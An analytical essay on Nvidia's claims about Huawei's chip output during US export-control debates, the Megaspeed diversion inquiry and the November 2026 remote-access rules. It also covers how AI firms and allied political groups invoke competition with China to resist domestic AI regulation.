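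Nvidia could answer that guaranteed customers give Huawei and SMIC a reason to build more factories. That is plausible over five or ten years, but the factories would need chipmaking tools, which separate export controls cover. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official who helped design the chip controls, told The Wire China that Nvidia owes much of its lead over Huawei to the controls on tools. If he is right, the American controls on tools help Nvidia by holding back its main Chinese competitor, even though the controls on chips lose it customers.

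### What Nvidia would earn

Huang gave the $50 billion figure at a conference in 2025, where, according to CNN, he compared the market to the whole of Boeing. The figure is his forecast for all AI chip sales in China, not just Nvidia's share, and he has a reason to make the lost business sound large. Still, even half of that market would bring Nvidia $25 billion if it were allowed to sell there.

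Nvidia's losses from export restrictions are better documented. When the Trump administration restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion. It has since said that its China business went to "zero".

That can only refer to direct sales. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's supply of AI computing power and smuggled chips for another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Most of these chips are presumably Nvidia's, and Nvidia earns money when they are first sold, whether or not it knows who will end up using them. It has therefore earned more from Chinese demand than from its sales in China alone.

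### The report Nvidia gave the government

The Wire China reviewed Nvidia's report and described it in July 2026. These are its figures for Huawei:

| Period | Nvidia's estimate |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Huawei sold 200,000 to 450,000 AI chips |
| 2025 | Huawei would sell 1 million |
| By the end of 2026 | SMIC will have made over 700,000 Ascend 910C chips, with output reaching 50,000 a month |
| 2027 | SMIC would be making several million Ascend 910B chips |

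The rows count different things, so the column's rise from a few hundred thousand chips to several million in three years doesn't measure growth. The first two rows are sales of all Huawei's AI chips, the third is production of one of its most advanced models, and the fourth is production of a less advanced one.

The report warned that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". It also predicted, without giving a date, that Huawei's production and sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed out of China. It did not mention that Nvidia's chips are more powerful than Huawei's. This is a serious omission in a claim about global supply, because customers need more of the weaker chips to get the same computing power.

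Nvidia took its estimates from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the consultancy SemiAnalysis, and Wall Street firms including Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, and did no new modelling. This counts in its favour because these organisations don't sell chips. But Nvidia still chose which estimates to quote and what to leave out, so its selection could be biased.

The report also cited news coverage of a stockpile of two to three million Huawei chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made them, and Huawei had obtained them illegally through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who studies chip policy, asked The Wire China why Huawei would go to TSMC if it could produce that many chips itself. A stockpile from a foreign factory doesn't show what China can manufacture, and Huawei can use it only once. It is better evidence that the controls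 needed stricter enforcement.

Nvidia declined to comment on the report, but a spokesperson said it was a fact that China could build competitive AI systems, and that leading Chinese models optimised for Chinese hardware proved it. This is weaker proof than it sounds, because a developer can train a model on Nvidia's chips and still have it run well on Huawei's. Training takes much more computing power than running a model, and until recently most Chinese companies preferred Nvidia chips for it, as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports. The spokesperson also said that national security comes first wherever it conflicts with a commercial opportunity.

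Gregory Allen, an expert on semiconductor controls who supports them, thinks Huawei is a threat but "not in the way Nvidia is claiming". Heim accepts that there are good arguments against export controls, but accuses Nvidia of using technical terms to confuse people instead of making those arguments.

### The official estimate of 200,000

Two officials gave the figure of 200,000 but described it differently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who gave it first, estimated that China could probably make about 200,000 advanced chips, of the kind that train AI or run smartphones, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zuhair's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says China Is Far Behind*. That left it unclear which chips he meant. On 12 June 2025, according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary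 who runs the export controls, whether this was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's. Kessler answered that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", and that most or all of them would stay in China.

Kessler estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 chips in 2025, while Nvidia estimated that it would sell a million, which could include chips from the TSMC stockpile. The two figures therefore conflict less than they seem to, but the official one still looks low. In December 2025 McGuire described 800,000 Ascend 910C chips as near the top of the range of outside estimates for that year's production. Kessler's figure is a quarter of that, and Nvidia's is above it.

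A low estimate helps the Commerce Department, which can present it as proof that its controls work. But Kessler also told the committee that China was "catching up quickly" and warned against "a false sense of security", according to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). His testimony is therefore hard to classify as either inflation or deflation.

### From a count of chips to a share of computing power

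To compare two chipmakers, multiply the number of chips each one makes by the power of each chip, then divide one product by the other:

Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's = (Huawei chips × power per Huawei chip) / (Nvidia chips × power per Nvidia chip).

McGuire calculated that 800,000 Ascend 910Cs would have 5.3% of the total processing power of the chips Nvidia made in 2025. By that calculation, Nvidia's output that year had the processing power of about 15 million 910Cs (800,000 / 0.053). Dividing any other number of 910Cs by 15 million gives their processing power as a share of Nvidia's.

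| Source of the count for 2025 | Huawei chips | Share of Nvidia's processing power |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler (capacity) | 200,000 at most | 1.3% |
| McGuire (high estimate of production) | 800,000 | 5.3% |
| Nvidia's report (sales) | 1,000,000 | 6.6% |

The last row probably overstates Huawei's computing power, because it treats every chip as a 910C and some were probably the weaker 910B. The estimates of 200,000 and one million Huawei chips therefore amount to about 1% and 7% of Nvidia's computing power. Even if Nvidia's count were exactly right, its conclusion about global demand would still be wrong. McGuire favours the controls, which is a reason to check his work, but the result doesn't depend on his choice of Huawei figure, since the last row uses Nvidia's.

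Heim's count leads to a similar conclusion. He estimates that the United States will have produced the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs between January 2025 and the end of 2026, or 2.5 million a month on average. The 50,000 a month forecast for SMIC in Nvidia's report is 2% of that. Huawei's whole stockpile of two to three million chips equals about one month of American output.

Epoch AI estimated sales instead of production. By its estimate, The Wire China reports, Huawei sold 6% of the world's AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, or about 3% after adjusting for their lower computing power. The adjustment implies that an average Huawei chip has about half the computing power of an average chip from other companies.

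Processing power is an incomplete measure because a chip also has to move data in and out of memory quickly. Heim says Huawei's newest chip, the 950PR from March 2026, has slower memory than Nvidia's H200, which came out in 2023. Including memory in the comparison would probably make Huawei look even weaker.

Supporters of the controls also count chips without adjusting for performance. In its letter of July 2025, the select committee compared Huawei's 200,000 chips with the 14 million AI chips that US companies expected to deploy that year, and noted that one of Elon Musk's data centres held more than 200,000. The committee discussed performance separately, but leaving it out of these counts made Huawei look stronger.

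Huawei sells nearly all its chips in China, so 3% of the world's computing power can still be a large share of what a Chinese laboratory can buy. Nvidia's claim that Huawei will take over the Chinese market is much better supported than its claim that Huawei can supply everyone else. McGuire nevertheless expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total performance to grow, even if Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027.

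### Huang's statements and the licence decisions

In July 2025, three months after the H20 restriction, Nvidia announced that it would apply to sell the chip in China again. The select committee objected that the H20 outperformed anything Huawei could make, and that this mattered more than how far it fell short of the best American chips. It proposed letting Nvidia sell only chips slightly better than China's own. Under such a rule, Nvidia could export better chips if Huawei's were stronger.

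Nvidia next wanted to sell versions of Blackwell, its most advanced line of chips. In the first week of November 2025 the White House press secretary said that this was "not something we're interested in selling" to China. That same week Nvidia posted a statement from Huang on social media:

"China is nanoseconds behind America in AI."

He added that America had to win by "racing ahead and winning developers". The select committee replied online that China might be nanoseconds behind in AI, but had been in Nvidia's backyard for years. It also accused the company of helping a blacklisted Chinese firm.

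No measurement supports Huang's "nanoseconds". Chinese models trailed by about seven months on average at the time. The White House had said in June that China's chips were one to two years behind, and that same week Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, told Chinese state media that his were a generation behind. Ren's remark is more telling because he sells the chips and would normally want customers to think well of them, though playing them down also gives Washington less reason to tighten the rules. Huang was obviously using a figure of speech, but it left readers with the impression that China was nearly level. No test could contradict that impression, because he didn't say whether he meant models, chips or something else.

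The timing fits the suspicion that Huang was lobbying, but it is weak evidence. Combs notes that Huang had given such warnings before. One decision or another about Nvidia's exports was pending for most of 2025, so almost anything he said about China would have come close to one. A change in his assessment when the policy changed would be stronger evidence. Earlier that year he had told reporters that the United States was ahead, but that China had built-in advantages, including half of the world's AI researchers. His "nanoseconds" remark is more alarming, but the two statements are compatible.

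In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Wire China concludes that the company's pitch and Huang's personal diplomacy had worked. The pitch may have worked, but Trump was also managing a trade dispute with Beijing, and the order of events doesn't establish how much the figures on Huawei influenced his decision. The House Select Committee on the CCP objected within days, writing that total computing power drives progress in AI and that DeepSeek was by then relying on smuggled Nvidia chips to train its models.

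China then refused the chips. By early 2026 the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026) reports that Lutnick assured senators in April that "we are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance". In July, at a hearing covered by Legis1, Kessler officially confirmed for the first time that H200s had begun shipping. Yet The Wire China reported the same month that the Chinese government had kept Nvidia out, and late in 2026 Hindustan Times wrote that Beijing had in effect blocked the imports to make local companies use Chinese chips. Both accounts could be true, because many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, which US export rules count as part of China.

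Beijing's refusal is a problem for Nvidia's argument. The company had told Washington that American controls were giving the market to Huawei, but when Washington relaxed them, the Chinese government kept the market closed. Beijing had begun closing it before the H200 decision. According to Combs, Reuters reported in the week of Huang's "nanoseconds" statement that Beijing had barred state-funded data centres from using American chips. Nvidia's defenders can reply that Beijing learned from three years of US restrictions not to depend on American suppliers. That may well be true, though it can't be tested, but it differs from Nvidia's argument in 2025 that a US licence was the way to hold Huawei back.

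### Megaspeed

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia chips, and many rented them abroad. Some rented from Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Southeast Asia. Some analysts estimate that Megaspeed has bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced chips to China in breach of export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business", according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. Nobody had announced any charges by 1 December 2026, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public court filings.

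The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. That investigation and Singapore's own are both still open.

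On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department placed Megaspeed and six connected companies on its Entity List. They now need a licence for any item under US export rules, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. One of the six is Apex, a subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent Megaspeed money. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the listing, according to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*.

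Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its customer well enough. House Democrats are investigating whether the company influenced how the Commerce Department handled the case. Nobody has published a finding on either question. Nvidia says it has formed a committee to oversee compliance with export controls.

If the allegation against Megaspeed is true, it also counts against Nvidia's account of Huawei, because Chinese buyers would have paid for smuggled Nvidia chips, despite the legal risk, while Huawei was selling its own chips in China. But the point doesn't depend on Megaspeed's guilt. Companies that lawfully rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia also either chose them over domestic chips or couldn't get enough domestic chips.

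### The rules of November 2026

A week before the Megaspeed listing, the Commerce Department acted against the rentals themselves. Its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's power. That equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

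The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between networked sites. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

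Nvidia had made a smaller move earlier in November, when it told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This would still have let an operator earn almost half its revenue from Chinese customers.

The new rules provide a partial test of Nvidia's argument. If Nvidia is right, Chinese laboratories that lose their rented Nvidia chips should turn to Huawei, which should then grow faster. Nvidia's critics expect the laboratories to slow down because Huawei can't fill the gap. Both could happen, one after the other.

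The first statements support both sides. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined effect of the chip rules and the American crackdown on distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term, but he also called the rules "a huge boost" that had made everyone more determined to switch to domestic chips. Zhang Yi, who founded a technology research firm, predicted that the switch would become "irreversible", which supports Nvidia's position.

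It is harder to establish what the laboratories have done. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek is said to be training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. Alibaba says it is training the next generation of Qwen on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. If both accounts are accurate, Chinese chips can now handle at least some of the most demanding work, which supports Nvidia's argument. But Alibaba's example shows that customers can leave Nvidia without going to Huawei. Companies also rarely plan and start a large training run within two weeks, so the November rules probably didn't cause either decision, though earlier controls or pressure from Beijing could have.

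All these speakers have their own interests. Alibaba owns T-Head, so claiming that Qwen trains on T-Head's chips advertises them. It also pleases a government that wants companies to buy Chinese. DeepSeek can likewise please the government by being seen to use Huawei's chips, though the reports that it uses them are unconfirmed. Lau's admission deserves more weight because telling investors about delays hurts his company, but it also gives Tencent an excuse if Hunyuan disappoints for other reasons. Chinese executives may also complain about the rules hoping Washington will soften them, or play down the damage to reassure customers.

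The physical limits on production are easier to trust than the statements. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has started to produce a type of memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of its output is usable. South Korean companies began shipping the same type in 2022. SMIC still can't make the most advanced chips. Demand for Huawei's products can rise overnight, but these companies will need years to increase production enough to meet it. Large Chinese companies also have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find computing power to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. If losing access to new Nvidia chips caused little disruption at first, that wouldn't show that Huawei had replaced them.

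Existing rental arrangements can continue without a licence until mid-February 2027. The models Chinese companies begin training after that, and the chips they train them on, will be better evidence about Huawei than anything Nvidia or its customers have said.

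## How do AI companies use China to argue against regulation?

Nvidia warns about Huawei to win permission to sell in China. AI developers and their investors also warn about China, but often to avoid regulation at home. They say that safety tests, state laws or limits on training data would slow American developers and let China take the lead. A long delay would matter because the American lead is six or seven months. But they seldom estimate how long a particular rule would delay American developers, and without an estimate nobody can tell whether the rule threatens that lead.

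The argument has four premises:

1. China is close behind the United States in AI.
2. Regulation slows American developers.
3. China will not slow down too.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the regulation would prevent.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters of deregulation also assume, usually without saying so, that the speed a country gains by deregulating will turn into a lasting lead. He thinks their whole argument fails. Abiri teaches law at Peking University, a Chinese state university, so some readers may suspect he wants American companies to slow down. But he criticises both Beijing and Washington, and much of his evidence comes from Western sources that anyone can check.

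### How many months a rule would cost

A rule could shorten America's lead of about seven months in two ways. It could delay every release by a fixed time, for instance while the developer finishes a safety test. The lead then shrinks once, by the length of the delay. Or the rule could slow the research itself, for instance by diverting engineers to paperwork, and then the loss grows every month. If the lead starts at L months, and the rule slows American progress by a fraction s while China continues as before, the lead after t months is roughly

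L − s × t.

The lead disappears after L / s months. The table applies this to a seven-month lead. The effects are illustrations, not estimates for any real law.

| Effect of the rule | Lead after one year | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Every release one month later | 6 months | 6 months |
| Every release six months later | 1 month | 1 month |
| Progress 5% slower | 6.4 months | 5.2 months |
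| Progress 20% slower | 4.6 months | None |

The industry's alarm would be justified if a rule slowed progress by a fifth, but not if it only required a one-month test. Even these figures probably overstate the loss, because they rest on the assumption that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. Abiri describes how discoveries spread through published models, security breaches and researchers who change jobs. If Chinese developers partly follow American ones, a rule that slows American progress also slows Chinese progress. Developers can also use a model internally while they wait to release it.

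Compliance costs give another rough estimate of how much regulation would shorten the American lead. In its proposals to the White House, OpenAI (2025) stated that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. If this advantage accounts for the whole seven-month lead, a rule that used up 5% of an American developer's resources would shorten its lead by 7 × log₁₀(1/0.95) months, or about five days. The assumption is crude, since the lead also depends on talent and on how much Chinese companies copy. The calculation also doesn't apply to a rule that makes developers wait, because money can't shorten a fixed waiting period. But it suggests that compliance costs matter much less than delays.

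Direct evidence about delay is thin and comes mostly from other industries. Abiri cites IBM's report that new data standards cut the time it took to clear outside data by 58%. He also cites a British programme that lets financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision, which cut authorisation time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992.

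These examples mostly show that well-run regulation is faster than badly run regulation, but the companies are comparing regulation with no regulation. The drug example may even help the companies' case, because ten months, though quick for a drug review, is longer than the whole American lead in AI. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can do damage. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

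### What China regulates

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that President Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his AI order without asking whether China would do the same, and that China obviously would not.

China introduced binding rules for generative AI in 2023. Companies that offer it to the Chinese public must file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". According to Abiri, regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. An American rule that caused the same delay would use up nearly the whole lead. Approvals became faster once companies knew what paperwork to submit, and Abiri says most leading Chinese models then cleared the process within weeks. By March 2025, regulators had registered 346 services.

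Sacks was therefore wrong if he meant that China leaves AI unregulated, but a narrower claim is more defensible. China's rules apply to products for the public, so they don't stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model. They exist largely to protect the Communist Party's control of information. Beijing also dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. None of this suggests that Beijing would match an American law that required, for example, testing models for their ability to help make weapons.

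China's willingness to regulate AI may depend partly on what Washington does. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one person's remark, but it is plausible that each government could cite the other's refusal to regulate as its reason for not regulating, so neither does.

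### Comparing the two dangers

In an essay against AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest single risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a given safety rule is a mistake. No single rule decides whether China wins, so the question is how much the rule changes the chance of each bad outcome. On these grounds, a rule does more harm than good only if

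Competition with China is a sound reason to reject an AI regulation only if the regulation would add more expected harm by raising the chance of losing the lead than it would prevent by lowering the chance of an AI disaster. The expected harm in each case is the change in the chance of the event multiplied by the harm it would cause.

Suppose a testing law raised the chance of losing the lead by a tenth of a percentage point and lowered the chance of a disaster by one point. The law would do net harm only if losing the lead were more than ten times as bad as the disaster. Nobody has reliable numbers for any of these probabilities or harms, but someone can consistently believe that Chinese dominance is the worst possible outcome and still support the law.

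Abiri thinks that racing without rules makes a country less safe. He expects the harm to come first from hacking and disinformation, then from AI that helps small groups make biological weapons, and eventually from systems that nobody controls. He also argues that a lead of a few months is too short to be worth much, but concedes that racing this way might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits.

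Many people in Washington and the AI industry have believed that AI could improve very suddenly and that whoever got there first would stay ahead for good. If so, gaining a few months at the right moment could justify almost any sacrifice. But the same belief also strengthens the case for regulation, because an AI powerful enough to secure permanent dominance would be extremely dangerous if it didn't work as intended.

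### Zuckerberg's testimony, 2018

The use of China to argue against regulation predates ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, begins its timeline *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* in November 2017. That month Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that China would catch up by 2020 and that by 2025 "they will be better than us". American models were still ahead in 2025. The timeline follows the argument through later disputes over antitrust, privacy and accountability for algorithms.

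On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of users' data. According to Transformer, he described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat". He also said that restrictions on American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the country "fall behind Chinese competitors". Abiri cites Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing, which show that he had prepared to answer calls to break up Facebook by saying that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

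At the same hearing, Zuckerberg promised to give users everywhere the protections in the European Union's new privacy law, including special controls on face recognition, "regardless of what the regulatory outcome is" (CNN, 2018). The two statements are compatible if he objected to bans but could accept a duty to ask for consent. Still, he probably would not have offered to apply the European controls worldwide if he had thought they would make Facebook lose its lead over Chinese rivals.

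Fortune (2018) recounts that Senator Dan Sullivan invited Zuckerberg to agree that only America could have produced Facebook. Zuckerberg started to praise Chinese internet companies instead, and Sullivan laughed and told him that he was supposed to say yes. The exchange suggests that Zuckerberg was not simply flattering the senators' patriotism. His answer was accurate, since China did have very large internet companies, but it also suited him because he wanted to argue that Facebook needed its size.

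### SB 1047

In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first American proposal to require AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

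The claim was weaker in 2024 than it would be today, because China's lag peaked at 14 months that May. Safety testing alone would have had to delay American models by more than a year to put China ahead. Even a bill that slowed American research by a fifth would have taken almost six years to erase that lead.

SB 1047 never became law, so how much harm it would have done is unknown. By June 2026 China had probably taken the lead in open-weight models anyway. This shows that China could get ahead in one part of the field without the bill, but not that the bill would have been harmless.

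### OpenAI's 2025 submission

In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation, published 10,068 responses. In its response, submitted on 13 March, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document and finds that OpenAI invoked China to support every proposal.

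OpenAI was fairly careful in assessing Chinese capability. It judged DeepSeek's R1 to be "at best on par with several US models" and wrote that America's lead is "not wide and is narrowing". Epoch's measurements broadly support this assessment.

In arguing for its preferred policies, OpenAI listed four strategic advantages for China. Two were Beijing's ability to marshal resources quickly and its influence over countries that need infrastructure money. The other two were American state laws on AI and copyright rules in democratic countries, which OpenAI wanted governments to change for its own benefit.

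OpenAI asked for relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. That figure counts proposals, most of which might never pass, and does not measure delay. OpenAI suggested a voluntary partnership in which the federal government would test models and share intelligence about threats. Participating companies would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, and OpenAI cited SB 1047 as an example of such rules. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would require an act of Congress.

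OpenAI also wanted the government to protect AI training as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. It called this "a matter of national security" in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy warns* (2025). It argued that Chinese developers would ignore copyright and probably had the same data already, so a strict rule would put only American developers at a disadvantage.

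That is a reasonable argument for letting American developers use the material, but it doesn't show that they should get it free. Congress could allow the training and require developers to pay the authors, and American models would still learn from the same books. OpenAI could reply that paying millions of rights holders is impractical, or that the money would come out of research. Those objections deserve an answer, but they are about licensing costs, in which OpenAI has an obvious stake.

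OpenAI supported some regulation. It wanted to keep a version of the export controls and to coordinate bans on Huawei chips in other countries. It also suggested that allies might have to ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy. Such a ban would remove some of OpenAI's competitors. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a wider shift of this kind. It says that the industry mostly used the race with China to resist rules until about 2023, and that the race has since also served to justify subsidies, public investment and controls that favour the largest American companies. AI Now adds that this no longer helps everyone in the industry, with chip companies such as Nvidia the main exception.

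AI Now's evidence shows who gains from the China argument and when they use it, but it can't show that the argument is wrong. A timeline of cases in which companies mentioned China also doesn't show how often they lobbied without mentioning it.

### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Supporters said that without the ban, the United States would lose the race to China. The ban did not become law, but in July the administration's AI Action Plan discouraged state rules.

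Ten years is about 17 times the average lag. The argument from China also leaves no obvious point at which regulation could begin, because rules might make America lose a narrow lead or, if it falls behind, stop it from catching up. Supporters of the argument could avoid this problem by specifying how large a lead would make regulation safe.

The American Edge Project, a policy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, has argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow innovation and give China a chance to surge ahead. The concern about a patchwork is sensible, because fifty different laws could be expensive to follow even if each were mild, and small companies would struggle most. A single federal law would also solve that problem, but OpenAI proposed replacing the state laws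 with a voluntary scheme.

Kelly went further in 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules. Kelly claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Even if such a campaign exists, it doesn't make a proposed rule any better or worse.

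### Leading the Future and the $5,000 videos

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman launched a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but must disclose their donors and may not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs, one to shape AI policy in California and one to support state candidates who share its views.

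Leading the Future also has a connected non-profit, Build American AI, which is a dark-money group, a politically active organisation that need not name its donors. In May 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI was paying for a social media campaign in two stages. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* describes one Instagram post by an influencer with 1.4 million followers. The post was labelled as advertising but didn't name the sponsor, and someone later added a line about the partnership with Build American AI.

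In the second stage, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese technology as a threat to Americans' safety and prosperity. In one suggested script, the speaker has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake America in AI, and she worries that it could then get her children's data and take American jobs. WIRED's sources were an employee of one agency, SM4, and several influencers who had received offers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that some influencers turned the work down because they disliked the focus on China.

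The script is misleading about data. Whether a Chinese company can see an American child's information depends mainly on which apps the family uses and what the law allows, not on which country has the best AI model.

Leading the Future had said that executives at OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and the AI search company Perplexity supported it. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had not given them money or other support. Palantir also denied funding them. WIRED could not get a comment from Andreessen Horowitz or Perplexity. These denials don't contradict Leading the Future's statement, because an executive can support a super PAC without the company paying. But Brockman is OpenAI's president, so he has a conflict of interest regardless of who paid for the videos.

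A second investigation found a larger network but less certain evidence of payment. Model Republic, an outlet with ties to the AI industry critic the Midas Project, published *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* in November 2026. Its reporter traced shortened web links that passed through a tracking address apparently used by Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers per click. He concluded that more than 80 influencers had "likely" received money to promote mostly pro-industry articles. Only one of the posts was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. The links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they don't identify its clients. Urban Legend declined to comment.

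The content of those campaigns suggests that "the AI industry" is not a single lobby. Some of the articles defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, while Build American AI's script presents China as a danger to American families. Other articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke".

### The case that the cost is real

The best version of the companies' argument about China begins with enforcement. OpenAI pointed out in its submission that American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This matters most for open-weight models. If a state makes it costly for an American company to release one, a business can download a Chinese model instead, in which case the law has shifted the risk without reducing it.

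America's small lead over China also makes regulation harder to defend. When America was 14 months ahead, it could have stayed ahead despite a six-month approval process. It couldn't easily do so now, and Baidu's experience shows that a regulator can take that long to review an unfamiliar product. Separate reviews by several states can add to the delay.

Abiri's reply that leads don't last is only partly convincing. Chinese developers do catch up with each American model within months, but by then American companies have usually released a better one, and a lead can matter for as long as companies keep renewing it. As further evidence of rapid convergence, he cites a fall in the gap between the best American and Chinese models from 9.3% to 1.7% on a popular leaderboard, but the difference in scores doesn't measure how many months behind the Chinese models are.

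He argues that a country which regulates alone becomes safer and may not even slow its AI development, although his title suggests a trap in which each country would like to regulate but would fall behind if it did so alone. If he is right, the United States should pass good rules whatever China does. But if regulating alone would put it at a disadvantage, it may need an agreement with Beijing first, at least for the rules that would set it back most.

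The argument about competition with China is therefore strongest against long approval processes, conflicting state requirements and rules that Chinese developers can ignore. It is much weaker against a short test that has a firm deadline and also applies to foreign models sold in the United States. A company that objects only to damaging rules could say which tests it would accept and how long they should take.

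### Developers who asked for rules

Some developers have not opposed all regulation, which suggests that they care about more than avoiding its costs. *Regulate or Compete?*, a forum post written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's main model, lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those who saw a need for guardrails. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on AI regulation that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. In 2025 Anthropic urged the government to develop the ability to test any powerful AI system quickly.

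These requests had limits. Amodei also told the senators that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. Anthropic's 2025 submission asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Two months after OpenAI's submission, Altman told another Senate hearing that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Almost any safety test takes some time, so that condition could rule out a lot of regulation.

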